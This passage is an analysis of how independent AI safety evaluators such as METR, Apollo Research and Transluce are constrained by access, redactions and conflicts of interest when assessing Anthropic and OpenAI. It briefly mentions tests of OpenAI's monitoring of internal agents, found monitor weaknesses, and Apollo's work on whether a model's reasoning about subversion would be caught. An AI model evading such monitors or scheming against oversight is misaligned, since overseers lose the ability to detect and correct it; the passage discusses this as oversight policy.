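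The assessment is a weak test of whether Anthropic would tolerate a conclusion it disliked. It is hard to say which result a self-interested company would have wanted, since rapid progress attracts both investors and regulators, and Amodei had already made AI-driven acceleration his main public concern. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's companion review is a better test, because in it METR questioned Anthropic's own verdict on the threshold.

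Partway through the project, Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and readers know about the withdrawal only because METR disclosed it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that claims to take safety seriously has an obvious interest in the result of such a check. Withdrawing the check also hides more than redacting the result would, because the evaluator never learns the result.

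### Dependence on access

Refusing payment removes one source of bias, and METR can afford to refuse it. METR says that by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But donors can't give METR access to an unreleased model. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator can't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial requirement, but it can't do this kind of work without a company's cooperation.

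METR said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Other companies read the same reports, so one report could affect METR's access to several of them. If a harsh report gave each of four companies an independent 10% chance of refusing to work with METR again, METR would have a 34% chance of losing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴). An evaluator might then soften a criticism so that it could test the next, more dangerous model. This would be a conflict of interest even though the evaluator's motive was to protect the public.

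Familiarity is another problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, a METR team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review the team member's work, which is about as much as an evaluator can do in a field with so few experts.

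Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. This is a strong objection to Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors have legal authority. (*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR itself never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.) But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. METR can't stop a release, but it found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, corrected the count in the staff survey and showed that the August report sounded more reassuring than the private estimate.

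Some evaluators also have, or might have, other business with the companies they assess. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment. The work may be very useful for making models safer, but it puts Goodfire partly in the position of an in-house evaluator, who helps build the product and then reports on it.

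Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies in which Apollo and OpenAI tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. This experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it may also make Apollo slower to doubt methods it has already studied. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher, which it advertises alongside its monitoring work. One question in the pilot is whether OpenAI would detect a model's reasoning about subversion. A company with a monitoring product could gain from finding that OpenAI would not, so a second interest can also bias an evaluator towards bad news.

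### Proposals for stronger terms

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare agreements instead of piecing them together from announcements and leaks. The standard would be more effective if evaluators also refused to work below it. Only a few organisations can do this work, so a company that needed a credible evaluator would struggle to find a more compliant one. An evaluator who refused alone might lose the work to a competitor.

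Disclosure of redactions is already fairly common. METR and Transluce can reveal when redactions matter to their conclusions, and Apollo Research considers it essential to have the right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". As with a registered drug trial, readers learn that evidence exists even when they can't see it. But the evaluator still has to decide which redactions are important enough to mention. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies remove some interesting supporting details without noting each one.

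A more informative rule would require disclosing whether each redacted item raised or lowered the evaluator's estimate. If Anthropic had cut ten items and nine of them pointed to faster acceleration, readers would have reason to suspect that it was hiding more than trade secrets. Disclosing the direction would rarely reveal a technical secret, although METR found some of its redactions hard to describe at all without giving away what Anthropic wanted to protect.

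Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller set of terms. Evaluators would get the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess risk, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would keep editorial control and flag any redaction that affected their conclusions. If the company didn't resolve a serious concern, evaluators would take it to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

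The 2026 agreements meet some of these terms. Apollo, METR and Transluce all have some right to explain redactions, and Transluce can go to a board committee. But OpenAI gives its evaluators access for fixed periods or to selected training runs, not continuous access, and its contract with Transluce lets it decide on further access without a stated duty to give reasons.

Charnock and colleagues would also make a senior employee responsible for the company's response and require the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt. METR's second monitoring exercise shows why this matters. In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found new weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems. An evaluator still working inside OpenAI could have checked those fixes, which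 METR has not verified, according to Bot Mutiny.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period for fixing problems before publication. Such delays are common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that a risk report was misleading, since attackers gain nothing from that and customers may be relying on the report in the meantime. A fixed deadline would stop the company from using the delay to block publication indefinitely.

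Continuous access would make dependence on the host worse in one respect. The loan officers in Argentina grew more optimistic about their clients over two years, and evaluators who share an office with their hosts might do the same. Replacing part of the team each year would limit this. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period would reduce an evaluator's incentive to please the host only if it delayed moves to the host company, since delaying moves to competitors only protects trade secrets.

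METR wants regular outside assessments across the industry, with clearer standards for what evaluators and the public can see. The assessments would cover a company's internal use of AI as well as individual releases. If every leading company had to take part, none could avoid scrutiny by quietly dropping out, and an evaluator would worry less about losing access after a harsh report. But a company could still switch evaluators unless an independent body chose them.

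A government could also read the material withheld from the public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. Anthropic's trade-secret argument is much weaker against disclosure to a few officials bound by confidentiality than against publication to every competitor. The officials could have their own experts check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings.
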